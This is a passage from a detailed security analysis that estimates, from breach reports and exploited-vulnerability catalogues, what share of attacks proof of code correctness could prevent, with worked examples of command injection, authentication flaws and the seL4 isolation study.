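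Verizon also found a "human element" in 62% of breaches, meaning that someone contributed unintentionally, for example by making a mistake or believing a caller. A breach can involve both a human element and a code defect, so the other 38% isn't an upper limit on the share that proof could have prevented.

The sample is a bigger worry, because Verizon says its findings do not represent all breaches. Its margin of error, no more than 0.9 percentage points for breaches as a whole, covers only chance variation. For this edition, Verizon collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. When a gang uses one flaw to steal from several hundred companies and then names them all, each company can count as a separate breach. Some of the jump from 20% to 31% may therefore reflect the change in what Verizon collected.

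Ransomware gangs also invent victims to appear more successful. Verizon compared the victims each gang had named with payments to the gang's cryptocurrency wallets, and found that about 9% of the median gang's named victims had paid. In a separate set of ransomware cases, 31% of victims had paid. Part of the gap may exist because gangs often don't name victims who pay quickly, but Verizon suspects that many of the published names are false.

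### Mandiant's investigations

Mandiant, a Google company that organisations hire after serious intrusions, found a similar figure in its own cases. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. Where investigators could identify the attackers' first step, it was an exploit in 32% of cases. Voice phishing, which largely corresponds to Verizon's pretexting, came second at 11%. Email phishing fell from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025.

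Exploits have ranked first on Mandiant's list for six years in a row, so they probably didn't rank first in Verizon's data just because of how Verizon collected its records that year. Their share varies much more, both by region and by year. In 2025 it was 28% in the Americas and 51% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In Japan and the Asia-Pacific region it fell from 64% to 33% in one year. A few large campaigns could easily cause swings of this size.

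| First step | Verizon, breaches excluding error and misuse | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, ransomware | Mandiant, cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% | 27% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Phishing by email (for Verizon, also by text) | 16% | 6% | – | 15% |
| Voice phishing or pretexting | 6% | 11% | – | 23% |
| Access gained earlier by another group | – | 10% | 30% | – |
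| Break-in at a supplier | – | 5% | – | 17% |
| Insider | Excluded | 6% | – | 14% |

A dash means that the source does not list the category separately. Mandiant's percentages exclude cases where investigators could not find the first step.

Mandiant counts a case as an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE identifier, so its exploit figure omits some code defects. Flaws in widely used products normally get a CVE, but a flaw in a website that a company wrote for itself usually does not, even though a proof might have excluded it. Mandiant lists SQL injection separately, among its smaller categories. The exploit figure also includes some design flaws, because a CVE can describe a dangerous feature that worked as intended, as Log4Shell arguably did. Estimating how many requires a breakdown by type of flaw.

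### Why exploits are rare in cloud cases

Exploits account for only 6% of first steps in Mandiant's cloud cases, where intruders reached computing or software that the victim rented over the internet. The most likely reason is the difference in who maintains the software. A company that runs its own file-transfer server exposes that program's flaws to the internet and has to install the fixes itself. When a company rents an online service instead, the provider runs the software and can fix a flaw for every customer at once, so the company mainly exposes its employees' accounts. An attacker who wants one customer's data will often find it easier to trick an employee over the phone than to exploit a flaw in the provider's code.

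Campaigns by two groups that relied on phone calls probably widened the difference that year. Mandiant attributes significant cloud thefts to these groups, and one of their campaigns was the series of thefts from Salesforce customers. Without these campaigns, the same number of exploits would have made up a larger share of cloud cases.

Some software exploits may also appear under other headings, such as break-ins at suppliers. In one case, intruders broke into an online software provider using SQL injection and a web shell, a hidden page that let them run commands on the server. They then used the provider's access to enter the systems of a US legal organisation and a government body. For those two victims, the intruders came in through a supplier. Break-ins at suppliers make up 17% of the cloud cases, and Mandiant does not report how many of them began with a software flaw.

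The low figure suggests that proving more of the cloud providers' code correct would prevent few of the cloud break-ins that Mandiant currently sees. If organisations keep moving from their own servers to rented services, the share of break-ins that correct code would prevent could fall even if software doesn't improve. But the figure doesn't prove that the providers' code matters little. Large cloud companies employ many security engineers, and their work may be one reason why attackers turn to employees.

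### Flaws that already had a fix

Many victims of exploited vulnerabilities had not installed an available fix. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the exploited flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue. The organisations had completely fixed only 26% of those found on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. They had fixed another 58% on only some machines and left 16% unfixed. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

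Neglect is only part of the explanation. The median organisation had 16 of these vulnerabilities to fix in 2025, up from 11. Verizon also analysed more than a billion scanning records and found that 60% to 70% of known vulnerable installations were still unfixed a week after detection, regardless of the year or how well organised the company was. Verizon suggests this may be close to a practical limit on how fast organisations can patch.

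The preventable share assumes that code is proved correct before release, so it can include break-ins through flaws that customers hadn't patched. If customers installed proved replacements for software already in use as fast as they fix flaws now, attackers could still use the old flaws against many installations weeks later. In Verizon's 2025 data, 35% of vulnerable installations were still unfixed after 28 days, and about 9% looked likely to stay that way indefinitely.

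Some equipment would never receive the replacement code. Verizon's researchers found 45,000 to 50,000 mobile-network modems on the internet that their maker no longer supports, many of which probably connect remote industrial sites. Owners would have to replace the modems, which Verizon says is difficult even for well-intentioned organisations.

Installing code that has been proved memory-safe could replace many later patches, because the proof rules out every memory error in the code, including those nobody has found yet. An ordinary patch removes only flaws that someone has already found, so customers have to install another when the next one appears. Customers would still have to install updates for other reasons, and each new version would need its own proof.

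Proof would help most where no fix exists at the time of the attack. The three vulnerabilities that Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were all zero-days in business software: SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint. At least four groups had probably used the NetWeaver flaw before SAP patched it in April, and six more used it afterwards. Faster patching might have protected the victims of the later six groups, but not those of the first four. According to Verizon, attackers exploited 29% of KEV vulnerabilities before public disclosure in 2025. This is a share of flaws, so it doesn't show what share of victims had no chance to patch.

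Attackers also keep exploiting flaws for a long time. Nearly half of the KEV vulnerabilities for which Verizon had exploitation data were under attack almost every day, and 80% of those had received their CVE identifiers before 2024. Patching could have prevented many of the resulting break-ins with far less effort than proving the code correct. As in the Capital One case, either of two remedies could have been enough to prevent the same incident.

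### What the first step leaves out

A breach that begins with a phone call may still depend on a software flaw later, which statistics on initial access would not record. An attacker who has taken over an ordinary employee's account often needs administrator privileges to reach the valuable data, and one way to get them is to exploit a flaw in the operating system.

Intruders seem to exploit software flaws to gain extra privileges in only a minority of incidents, though the evidence is thin. Verizon examined incidents detailed enough to show how intruders gained these privileges. It reports that 9% involved exploiting a vulnerability, but also that 83% did not, which would put the share as high as 17%. Many of these intruders probably had alternatives, such as copying passwords from a computer's memory, so removing the flaw might not have stopped them. Of the 157 known techniques Verizon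 looked at for gaining extra privileges or stealing credentials inside a network, patching helps against only about 10%, while tighter permissions help against 65%.

Counting every stage of a breach also puts stolen credentials ahead of exploited vulnerabilities. Verizon found stolen credentials in 39% of breaches, three times their share as a first step, and exploited vulnerabilities in 32%, barely above their 31% share as a first step. In Verizon's records, attackers exploit flaws mainly to get in, but use stolen credentials at later stages too. Some of the difference may come from incomplete records, because ordinary logs record logins but may miss exploits inside the network.

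Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found that weaknesses in how organisations manage accounts and logins played a material role in nearly 90% of the company's investigations. Faulty code may have contributed to some of the same incidents, because "a material role" includes contributions at any stage. An intruder might exploit a flaw in a server and then find an account with far too many permissions, as happened in some form at Equifax. Such an incident would count towards the 90%, but proved code could still have prevented it.

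The first recorded step may also not be how the attack began. Mandiant says it typically records stolen credentials as the entry point when the earliest sign of an intruder is a successful login. Investigators may not know where the password came from, and it can leak through a memory error, as happened with Heartbleed. In 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers used access that a different group had already gained. Those earlier groups most often used compromised websites or malicious advertisements, so software flaws were probably not the usual origin. The headline category does not distinguish between these origins.

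Evidence that stolen passwords lead to ransomware has a similar weakness. Verizon found that 73% of ransomware victims had credentials leaked within the year, and that in half of those cases a leak occurred in the 95 days before the attack became public. Orlando describes this as a causal line from theft to ransomware. But even the small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, so if leaks were spread evenly, almost two would fall in any 95-day period. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence that a leaked password started an attack.

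In other cases the evidence is gone before anyone looks. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that intruders using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for an average of 393 days, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90. Investigators often could not determine how these intruders had entered. The intruders favour network equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor, which is also a common target for exploits. Exploits may therefore be more common in cases where the entry method is unknown than in cases where it is known, but Mandiant gives no estimate.

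### Ranking crimes by money

In a count of breaches, the theft of a small firm's customer list carries the same weight as the shutdown of a car manufacturer. Loss figures reflect the difference in damage, but they usually group crimes by how the criminals made money rather than how they got in.

The FBI's *Internet Crime Report 2024* records 859,532 complaints from the public and businesses, with losses of $16.6 billion. Some of its main categories show how little the ranking by number resembles the ranking by money:

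| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and impersonated messages | 193,407 | $70 million |
| Extortion | 86,415 | $143 million |
| Personal data breach | 64,882 | $1.45 billion |
| Investment fraud | 47,919 | $6.57 billion |
| Fake technical support | 36,002 | $1.46 billion |
| Business email compromise | 21,442 | $2.77 billion |
| Ransomware | 3,156 | $12 million |

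Phishing produced the most complaints but less than half a per cent of the losses, partly because a successful phishing message often leads to another crime that the FBI counts separately. Investment fraud cost the most, and its victims are generally tricked into sending the money themselves. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or manager, sometimes from a real mailbox, and persuades an employee to pay the wrong account. Correct software would still carry out both kinds of payment, because the victim or employee requests them.

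None of the FBI's categories corresponds to exploited software flaws, but the table allows a rough upper limit. If flaws caused every loss from personal data breaches, ransomware, malware and breaches at organisations, and none of the rest, they would account for about $1.8 billion, or 11% of all reported losses. If we exclude scams that do not normally involve a break-in, and count only these losses and business email compromise, the limit rises to 40%. The limit therefore varies almost fourfold depending on what counts as a security incident.

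The ransomware figure is far too low to use as an estimate of harm, because the FBI excludes lost business, staff time and repair costs, and counts only what victims report to its complaint centre. The attack on Change Healthcare in the same year cost UnitedHealth $3.09 billion, about 250 times the FBI's total for all ransomware.

Insurers see more of these costs because they pay for them. The *2025 Cyber Claims Report* from Coalition, which mainly insures small and medium-sized businesses, attributes 60% of the company's 2024 claims to business email compromise and fraudulent transfers. Ransomware was less common but cost more, with an average loss of $292,000 per claim, compared with $185,000 for transfer fraud and $35,000 for business email compromise. According to Coalition's *Cyber Threat Index 2025*, ransomware claims most often began with stolen credentials (47%), followed by software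 exploits (29%).

The 29% is close to Mandiant's 27% for ransomware, although the two companies have very different clients. Coalition scans its customers' systems and warns them about dangerous flaws, which may reduce the number of exploits in its claims. Its averages also exclude uninsured businesses and give little information about the largest losses, which can exceed what any policy covers.

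Those largest losses may matter more than all the typical ones together. Verizon puts the median ransom payment in 2025 at $139,875. It also cites an estimate that the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion. That attack halted production for five weeks and affected about 5,000 other organisations. At $1.33 to the pound, £1.9 billion is about 18,000 median ransoms, and Verizon's data for the year contain only 1,494 payments.

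The cause of one such attack can therefore determine whether most of a year's losses count as preventable. Marks & Spencer, the British retailer, lost an estimated £300 million after an attack in April 2025. Its chairman told Parliament that the attackers had got in by impersonating someone, which points to grade 4, a break-in that did not depend on faulty code. Jaguar Land Rover had not publicly explained how its attackers got in when the £1.9 billion estimate appeared, so this larger loss could not be graded.

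## Which kinds of software flaw attackers exploit

Just under a third of the break-ins in Verizon's and Mandiant's data began with an exploited vulnerability. Whether a proof would have stopped them depends on the kind of flaw. Memory errors are the simplest case because a generic proof rules them out. They probably make up between a fifth and a third of the flaws that attackers have recently exploited, much less than the widely repeated figure of about 70% of vulnerabilities. For most of the other exploited flaws, a proof could exclude the flaw only if someone had first stated the right property.

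### Where the 70% figure comes from

The figure comes from Microsoft and Google, which both make very large programs in C and C++. In 2019 Microsoft reported that memory errors accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities to which it assigns a CVE each year. Slides from Microsoft (2020) give about the same share for patches going back to 2006. Google's Chromium project develops the code behind the Chrome browser. Its *Memory safety* reports that around 70% of 912 high- or critical-severity bugs affecting the browser's stable version since 2015 were memory errors. Half of those were use-after-free bugs, in which a program gives up a piece of memory and then keeps using it.

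Both companies counted flaws whether or not attackers had exploited them. Microsoft's slides show that most of its vulnerabilities had no known exploitation. Chromium also left out its less serious bugs, a qualification that is often omitted. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), for example, gives 70% as the share of both companies' security vulnerabilities in general.

The figure has also influenced government advice. In *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, a post for CISA, Lord cited both companies and a Mozilla analysis in which 32 of 34 serious bugs were memory-related, and urged software makers to reduce and eventually eliminate such flaws. This is reasonable advice for companies with a lot of C and C++ code, but it doesn't follow that memory errors make up 70% of the flaws in all software.

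Memory errors accounted for about 18% of the 160,876 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and September 2026, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). The paper's main group of memory errors made up 17.3%, and rarer kinds made up another 1.1%. Many programs, including most websites, use languages such as PHP, JavaScript, Java and Python, which normally prevent these errors. According to *Vulnerability Abundance*, these languages still allow many other flaws, such as SQL injection on websites.

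Depending on the product, memory errors can account for almost none or almost all of the exploited flaws. *What Do They Fix?* (2025) examined 69 public exploits for Linux and Android since 2020 and found that 62 (90%) relied on a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds access. A generic proof of memory safety would therefore prevent many attacks on an operating system kernel but very few on an online shop written in PHP.

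### The ten most exploited weaknesses

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) ranks the weaknesses behind 182 known exploited vulnerabilities from the KEV catalogue, all published between June 2024 and June 2025. The ranking is based on severity as well as the number of vulnerabilities, so a weakness with six can rank above one with seven.

| Weakness, in MITRE's order | KEV entries | What goes wrong | What a proof would have to show | Grade |
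|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system command injection | 20 | A visitor's text becomes part of a command | Visitors' text can never add or change a command | 2 |
| Use after free | 14 | The program uses memory it has given up | Every access is to memory the program still holds | 1 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 12 | The program writes past the end of a memory area | Every write stays in bounds | 1 |
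| Missing authentication | 11 | An important function works without a login | Only people with the right login can reach the function | 2, sometimes 3 |
| Deserialization of untrusted data | 11 | The program rebuilds objects from an attacker's data, which can run code | Outside data can create only objects of approved types | 2, sometimes 3 |
| Path traversal | 10 | A file name containing "../" leads out of the permitted folder | Every file the program opens is in the permitted folder | 2 |
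| Code injection | 7 | The program runs a visitor's text as code | The program never runs visitors' text | 2 |
| Authentication bypass by another route | 6 | One route to a function checks the login and another does not | Every route to the function includes the check | 2 |
| Heap-based buffer overflow | 6 | The program overruns memory that it reserved while running | Every write stays in bounds | 1 |
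| Cross-site scripting | 7 | A web page passes one visitor's text to other visitors' browsers, which run it | Visitors' text never becomes code in a page | 2 |

MITRE does not assess whether a proof could exclude each weakness, so the grades are judgements about a typical case. Deserialization is among the harder ones to grade. It means rebuilding objects that a program converted into bytes to store or send. If a library is documented as rebuilding any object it receives, a product that gives it data from strangers may be working exactly as its makers specified, which would be grade 3. But the danger is now well known, and a competent team would usually limit which types of object outsiders can create.

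The ten weaknesses together have 104 entries. Of these, 34 are some form of injection and 32 are memory errors. The two login weaknesses account for 17, deserialization for 11, and path traversal for 10.

This ranking differs a good deal from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), which covers published vulnerabilities in general. The top four weaknesses on the general list are cross-site scripting, SQL injection, cross-site request forgery (tricking a logged-in person's browser into sending a request) and missing authorization (failing to check what a user may do). These four account for only 11 of the known exploited vulnerabilities, and the last two account for none. Command injection is ninth on the general list but first among exploited flaws.

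MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* offers several possible reasons for the difference. Attackers may prefer flaws that let them run their own code, and some kinds of attack are harder to detect. In cross-site request forgery, the victim's browser sends a valid request, and the trick behind it may happen outside the network that defenders monitor. Zero entries therefore don't show that attackers never exploit this weakness. Better detection would probably add grade 2 flaws to the catalogue and so reduce the proportion of memory errors.

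### Command injection: when text becomes a command

In May 2025 CISA added a command injection flaw in several GeoVision devices to its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*. The catalog records that a remote attacker could run any command on the devices without logging in.

A simple imaginary device shows how such flaws work. Its web page lets the owner test a network connection by typing in an address. The program puts the word "ping" in front of the address and passes the result to the shell, the part of the system that carries out typed commands. If the owner types 192.0.2.7, the shell runs

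ping 192.0.2.7

and reports whether that machine answers. An attacker types "192.0.2.7; reboot" instead. The shell treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of another, so it tests the connection and then restarts the device. The attacker could just as easily replace "reboot" with a command that downloads malicious software.

A generic proof would succeed for this program as long as the joined text fits in its reserved memory. Every common language allows a program to join two pieces of text and pass the result to the shell. Nothing in the code indicates that the owner should be able to choose an address but not a command.

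Someone therefore has to state that for every text *x* a visitor can send, the program runs exactly one command, ping with *x* as its only argument. The text with the semicolon is a counterexample, so any proof attempt fails until the programmer changes the code. The programmer can reject every character except digits and dots, or start ping directly, without the shell, and pass it *x* as a separate argument. The second fix makes the proof much easier because it no longer requires a mathematical model of the shell's complicated rules. Any mistake in that model would have become part of the trusted base.

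This property still allows another attack. Ping treats an argument that begins with a hyphen as an instruction about how to run, so on some systems an attacker who sends "-f" tells ping to send packets as fast as it can. The program still runs one command with one argument, as the specification requires. A stricter specification requiring *x* to be a valid network address rules out both attacks.

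As with SQL injection, the property to prove varies little from one program to another. A team could prevent most command injection flaws without proof by forbidding programmers from building shell commands from visitors' text.

### Missing authentication: deciding who may use a function

Properties about logins depend much more on the individual product. *Rust Won't Save Us* (Hanley, 2024), an analysis for the security company Horizon3, describes attacks on two products whose setup pages illustrate this.

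PaperCut, a program for managing office printers, has a page where the administrator first logs in at the end of installation. The page stayed available afterwards, so an outsider could open it and become an administrator.

A natural specification requires an administrator login for every administrative function. During installation no administrator exists yet, so the specification needs an exception for the setup pages. If the exception only lists those pages, PaperCut's flawed code satisfies the specification. To exclude the flaw, the specification must also require that the setup pages stop working once setup is complete.

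That would still not have been enough for Confluence, a program in which companies keep shared documents. One of its pages let outsiders change the server's internal settings, including the record of whether setup was complete. Attackers changed this record to "false", went through setup again and added their own administrator. The setup pages were available only while setup was recorded as unfinished, so the server met the improved specification. The specification also needed to rule out any outside request that makes setup incomplete again once it is complete.

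A competent team could have written all of these properties, but only after thinking carefully about setup. A proof tool could not have worked them out from the code, where a public login page and a forgotten setup page can look much the same. Some missing-authentication flaws belong in grade 3 because the makers never decided who should have access.

A stricter default would move many of them into grade 2. A team can specify that every function requires a login unless it appears on a short list of exceptions. If the team then forgets about a function, the proof fails, whereas with a list of protected functions, the forgotten function would be left open. People still have to review the exceptions, which would include the setup pages.

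### Other counts of exploited flaws

This problem is more prominent in Hanley's figures than in MITRE's. He examined the 41 critical vulnerabilities among the 212 that CISA added to the KEV catalogue from January 2023 to January 2024. Nearly half were what he calls insecure exposed functions, where the developers had made no apparent effort to keep outsiders from reaching dangerous code. In nearly 20%, the developers had tried to block outsiders but made a mistake, such as overlooking an address that an attacker had encoded twice. Memory errors made up 20%.

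Attackers had exploited three-quarters of those memory errors as zero-days. Hanley notes that zero-days typically do more widespread damage, since customers have no patch to install. Memory errors could therefore matter out of proportion to their number. But the evidence is slight, because 20% of 41 flaws is only about eight, of which about six were zero-days. Hanley also left out flaws with lower severity scores, which attackers can combine with others to do serious damage.

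Google's figures for zero-days are larger and more recent. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, roughly 35% of them memory errors. Earlier estimates of that share were about twice as high. Lord quotes a count by Google's Project Zero team in which 39 of one year's 58 zero-days, or 67%, involved memory corruption. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) cites a 2024 Google estimate of 75%.

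The products in each count probably explain much of the difference. In 2025, 43 of the 90 zero-days were in business software and equipment, where command injection and deserialization flaws were common. Browsers, where attackers rely heavily on use-after-free bugs, accounted for less than 10%. Charrier and colleagues think that browser makers' defences are working, but also that attackers have become better at hiding their exploits. If more browser exploits are going undetected, the 35% figure is too low.

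The same analysis found that attackers frequently exploited design flaws in business equipment, where the software behaved as its makers intended. These flaws are grade 3 by definition. Google does not give their share, which would put an upper limit on what even the best application-specific proofs could achieve.

Zero-days are also better evidence about spying than about ordinary crime. Google linked only nine of the 90 to groups that were probably or certainly motivated by money. It attributed more of them to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional government espionage groups.

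CISA's Vulnerability Review for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, published in August 2026, covered the whole KEV catalogue. It found that 41.5% of entries involved what MITRE calls stubborn weaknesses, according to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026). These are types of flaw that have appeared in MITRE's general top 25 nearly every year since 2019. *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) applies the 41.5% to MITRE's older category of "unforgivable" flaws, but Help Net Security reports instead that three of today's ten most common weaknesses would have met that older standard.

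The 41.5% reduces the problem of hindsight, because a team releasing a product in 2025 can hardly call a type of flaw unforeseeable when it has been on a public list since 2019. The team would still have had to work out what the general warning meant for its own product, as the Confluence case shows. The figure is not an estimate of what proof could prevent, because a weakness can recur for years without being easy to specify.

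### A low and a high figure

MITRE's list allows a rough estimate of the share of exploited flaws that proof could have excluded. If each vulnerability has only one label, the ten weaknesses cover 104 of the 182 entries. The other 78 have rarer weaknesses or descriptions too vague to classify. The estimate depends on which of the ten weaknesses we judge proof could exclude and on what we assume about the other 78 entries.

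| Weaknesses counted as provable | If none of the other 78 entries count | If the other 78 are like the 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors only | 18% | 31% |
| Also injection, path traversal and authentication bypass | 45% | 79% |
| All ten, including missing authentication and deserialization | 57% | 100% |

A reasonable low figure is 18% (32 memory errors out of 182 entries). It counts only grade 1 flaws and is probably too low, because some memory errors, such as out-of-bounds reads, fall outside the ten. Hanley's 20% is close, but Google's 35% for zero-days is nearly twice as high.

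A reasonable high figure is 79%. It leaves out all missing-authentication and deserialization flaws, although competent teams would have written specifications that ruled out many of them. But it also assumes, optimistically, that proof would work as well for the 78 unlisted entries as for the listed ones. A figure of 100% is not believable, because the catalogue includes cases such as Apache Superset, a data analysis program that came with a default secret key. Anyone who knew the key could forge a login, even if the program had been proved to check logins correctly.

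Memory-safe languages could deliver most of the lower figure, 18%, without a separate proof. Proof could mainly add the difference between 18% and 79%, and nearly all of that depends on people, or AI models working for them, writing the right specifications.

### How much the counts can bear

These shares rely on labels that MITRE did not check. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* explains that the labels came from the organisations that issue CVE entries or from public records. Some mistakes don't affect the grade, such as labelling a heap-based buffer overflow as an out-of-bounds write, because both are memory errors. But if the same vulnerability has both labels, the list counts it twice, and the true number of memory errors is below 32.

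Vaguer labels are harder to grade. "Improper input validation" could describe both Heartbleed's unchecked length and the semicolon in the ping example, but one is grade 1 and the other grade 2. The CISA review ranks this label as the most common weakness in the KEV catalogue, according to *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (Gale, 2026). Yet it has only two entries in MITRE's data for 2025, according to a tally that Joe (2025) posted to a mailing list. CISA's catalogue goes back much further, and analysts may have used the label more freely in the past.

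Analysts can classify the same attack differently. The MOVEit thefts are usually described as SQL injection, but Hanley classifies them under routing mistakes. MOVEit was supposed to accept certain requests only from the server itself, but an error in how it read them let outsiders in. Both descriptions are accurate, because the attackers needed more than one flaw.

Such combinations are called chains. Google found several in 2025 that used three or more vulnerabilities, each of which counts separately among the 90 zero-days. But, as with the failures at Capital One, removing any one of the flaws an attacker needs stops the attack, so the share of attacks that proof would stop can be well above the share of flaws it would exclude. Suppose that 35% of flaws are memory errors and that an attack uses three flaws chosen independently. The chance that none of them is a memory error is 0.65³, or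 about 27%, so generic proofs would break about 73% of such chains. The real figure is likely to be lower, since flaws in the same product tend to be of similar kinds and attackers can often find a substitute for a flaw that has been removed.

The KEV catalogue is also incomplete. Gale reports that the security company VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, while CISA added only 245 to the catalogue. Gale's employer sells protection against attacks on running software, which gives him an interest in emphasising the gap, but CISA does require firm evidence before it adds an entry. MITRE's sample is even narrower because it includes only recently published flaws. According to SecurityWeek (2026), 94 of the vulnerabilities that CISA added in 2025 dated from 2024 or earlier, including a Microsoft Office flaw from 2007.

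The entries also don't indicate how much harm each flaw caused. SQL injection has only four entries in MITRE's sample, yet the MOVEit thefts show how much damage one such flaw can do. Lagonsin reports that roughly one in five entries in the whole catalogue is linked to ransomware.

Attackers exploit only a small fraction of published vulnerabilities. MITRE's full dataset for the period has 39,080 records, so the 182 in the KEV catalogue are less than 0.5%. If CISA missed the same proportion of exploited vulnerabilities as VulnCheck's figures suggest it did in 2025, the share would still be under 2%. A tool that used proofs to eliminate thousands of vulnerabilities might therefore have prevented hardly any attacks, if attackers would not have exploited those vulnerabilities.

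Developers can't predict which individual flaws attackers will exploit, but they have a better idea of which products attackers will target. Nearly half of Hanley's 41 vulnerabilities were in appliances, which are ready-made devices or virtual machines that often sit at the edge of a network and face the internet. Security and networking products accounted for 21 of Google's 90 zero-days. Proving the code in these products correct would probably prevent more attacks than proving the same amount of code chosen at random. But memory safety alone would not be enough, because Google found that missing input checks and incomplete authorization were common in these products.

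## Studies that ask which past flaws and breaches would have been avoided

A catalogue label names the kind of flaw but rarely gives enough detail to judge whether a particular remedy would have stopped an attack. Several researchers have therefore examined past flaws or breaches one by one and asked what would have happened with the remedy already in place. They give most of the credit to remedies other than proof, such as splitting software into isolated parts, stronger logins and memory-safe languages. Their results also depend on some generous assumptions.

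### Linux's critical flaws and a verified kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. Linux puts almost everything in its kernel, including file systems, network code and device drivers, about 26 million lines of code in total. A mistake in any of it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A microkernel such as seL4 keeps only the most basic functions, in about 9,000 lines, and runs everything else as separate programs with as little access as possible, so an attacker who takes over the USB driver controls little else.

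In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) estimated how much difference this would make, using all 115 Linux vulnerabilities with a severity score of 9 or more out of 10 as of late 2017. No existing system combined seL4 with everything Linux can do, so they imagined one, running a bug-free application that needs a network connection, stored files and a display.

For each flaw, they worked out which part of the imagined system would contain it, whether the application relied on that part, and what an attacker could then do to the application. They assumed the worst case throughout, so if a description said that an attacker might be able to run code, they treated it as certain. Two of them scored each flaw independently, and the third decided where they disagreed. Three flaws had too little information to score, which left 112.

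| Effect on the application | Flaws | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by isolation alone | 33 | 29% | A driver for wireless USB devices computes a negative length, which the copying function treats as a huge one. As a separate program, the driver could not overwrite the kernel's memory |
| Eliminated if the kernel is also proved correct | 12 | 11% | Linux on some Nexus phones mishandled a type of memory page, so an application could gain the kernel's powers |
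| Strongly mitigated: only loss of a service | 19 | 17% | An attacker crashes the file system but cannot read the application's encrypted files |
| Weakly mitigated: data still at risk | 43 | 38% | An attacker controls the graphics processor and changes what the screen shows, perhaps to trick the user into typing a password |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% | A flaw in a touchscreen driver lets an attacker replace the phone's firmware and take control before the kernel starts |

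### Why isolation gets more of the credit than proof

The verified system eliminates 45 of the 112 flaws, or 40%. Of these, 33 would disappear even if the microkernel were unverified. The other 12 are in functions that every kernel has to perform, such as tracking which program may use which memory. Isolation can't contain a mistake there, because the kernel itself enforces that isolation.

Isolation also accounts for the improvement in the 62 mitigated cases. Biggs and colleagues emphasise that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical, but this figure includes the 43 that would still let an attacker read or change the application's data.

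The study estimates how much security developers could gain by proving the kernel's 9,000 lines and containing the rest, which is close to Buterin's proposal for a verified core and an insecure edge. The drivers and file systems in the imagined system have no proof and are as faulty as they are in Linux, so the 11% leaves out some flaws that proving all of the code would eliminate. The wireless USB flaw, for example, is a memory error, so a generic proof of the driver would have ruled it out too. The study does not classify flaws by whether such a proof would have ruled them out.

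Proving the rest seemed impossible at the time. Heiser (2018), in *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security*, put the original seL4 proof at about 12 person-years, lower than the counts of 20 and 27 mentioned earlier, and wrote that the effort grows with the square of the program's size. Linux is nearly 2,900 times as large as seL4, so by this rule proving it would take about 100 million person-years. AI-written proofs have since weakened this objection, at least for generic properties. If someone repeated the study with proved drivers as well, proof would probably account for a larger share of the flaws avoided.

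The 11% may also understate the benefit of proving the kernel correct. The researchers started from flaws in Linux, but an unverified microkernel would have its own flaws, which would not be on any list of Linux vulnerabilities. A single serious flaw in the microkernel could break the isolation that the other results depend on.

Biggs and colleagues give a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the flaws are related. Twelve of the 43 weakly mitigated flaws have identical scores and nearly consecutive identifiers, from CVE-2016-8424 to CVE-2016-8436, so they may well have come from one batch of similar reports. Those twelve make up 11% of the sample. Of the 115 identifiers, 88 date from 2015 to 2017, so the result mostly describes the flaws people were finding in those three years.

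Some of the scores are questionable too. The paper's text scores the file-system example as a loss of service only, but its full results table also lists a risk to data confidentiality and integrity. A reader of Heiser's post asked why one USB flaw counted as eliminated while another still exposed data. Heiser replied that the details were difficult to reconstruct after more than five years. Changing a few scores would not put proof ahead of isolation, but the scores depend heavily on how the authors imagined a system that did not exist.

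### Seventy breaches and three controls

Niels Provos, a security engineer who has worked at Google and Stripe, applied the same approach to whole breaches. In APNIC's *Three security invariants could prevent 65% of breaches* (2025), he describes using AI models to collect public information about some 70 breaches and analyze each one's technical cause. The sample included SolarWinds and the 2015 theft of records from the US government's personnel office. Provos then chose the controls to evaluate and used the models to assess which of them could have prevented each breach.

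According to these judgements, three controls could have prevented more than 65% of the breaches. The first is a hardware second factor, a physical device that employees must touch when they log in. The second, egress control, lets a company's servers contact only approved addresses on the internet. The third allows computers to run only known, trusted software.

None of these controls involves proving code correct, but the last two can stop attacks that exploit faulty code. In Log4Shell, for example, the victim's server had to contact a machine that the attacker controlled, and egress control would normally block that connection. Egress control can also enforce the property that a proof would have had to establish in the SolarWinds case, that the program contacts only listed addresses. Because the network blocks all other connections, nobody has to analyse the program or trust the system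 that built it.

Remedies can overlap, as in the Capital One case, so proof could have prevented more than the other 35%. Provos does not say how many of the 70 breaches involved a code defect, or how many each control would have stopped alone.

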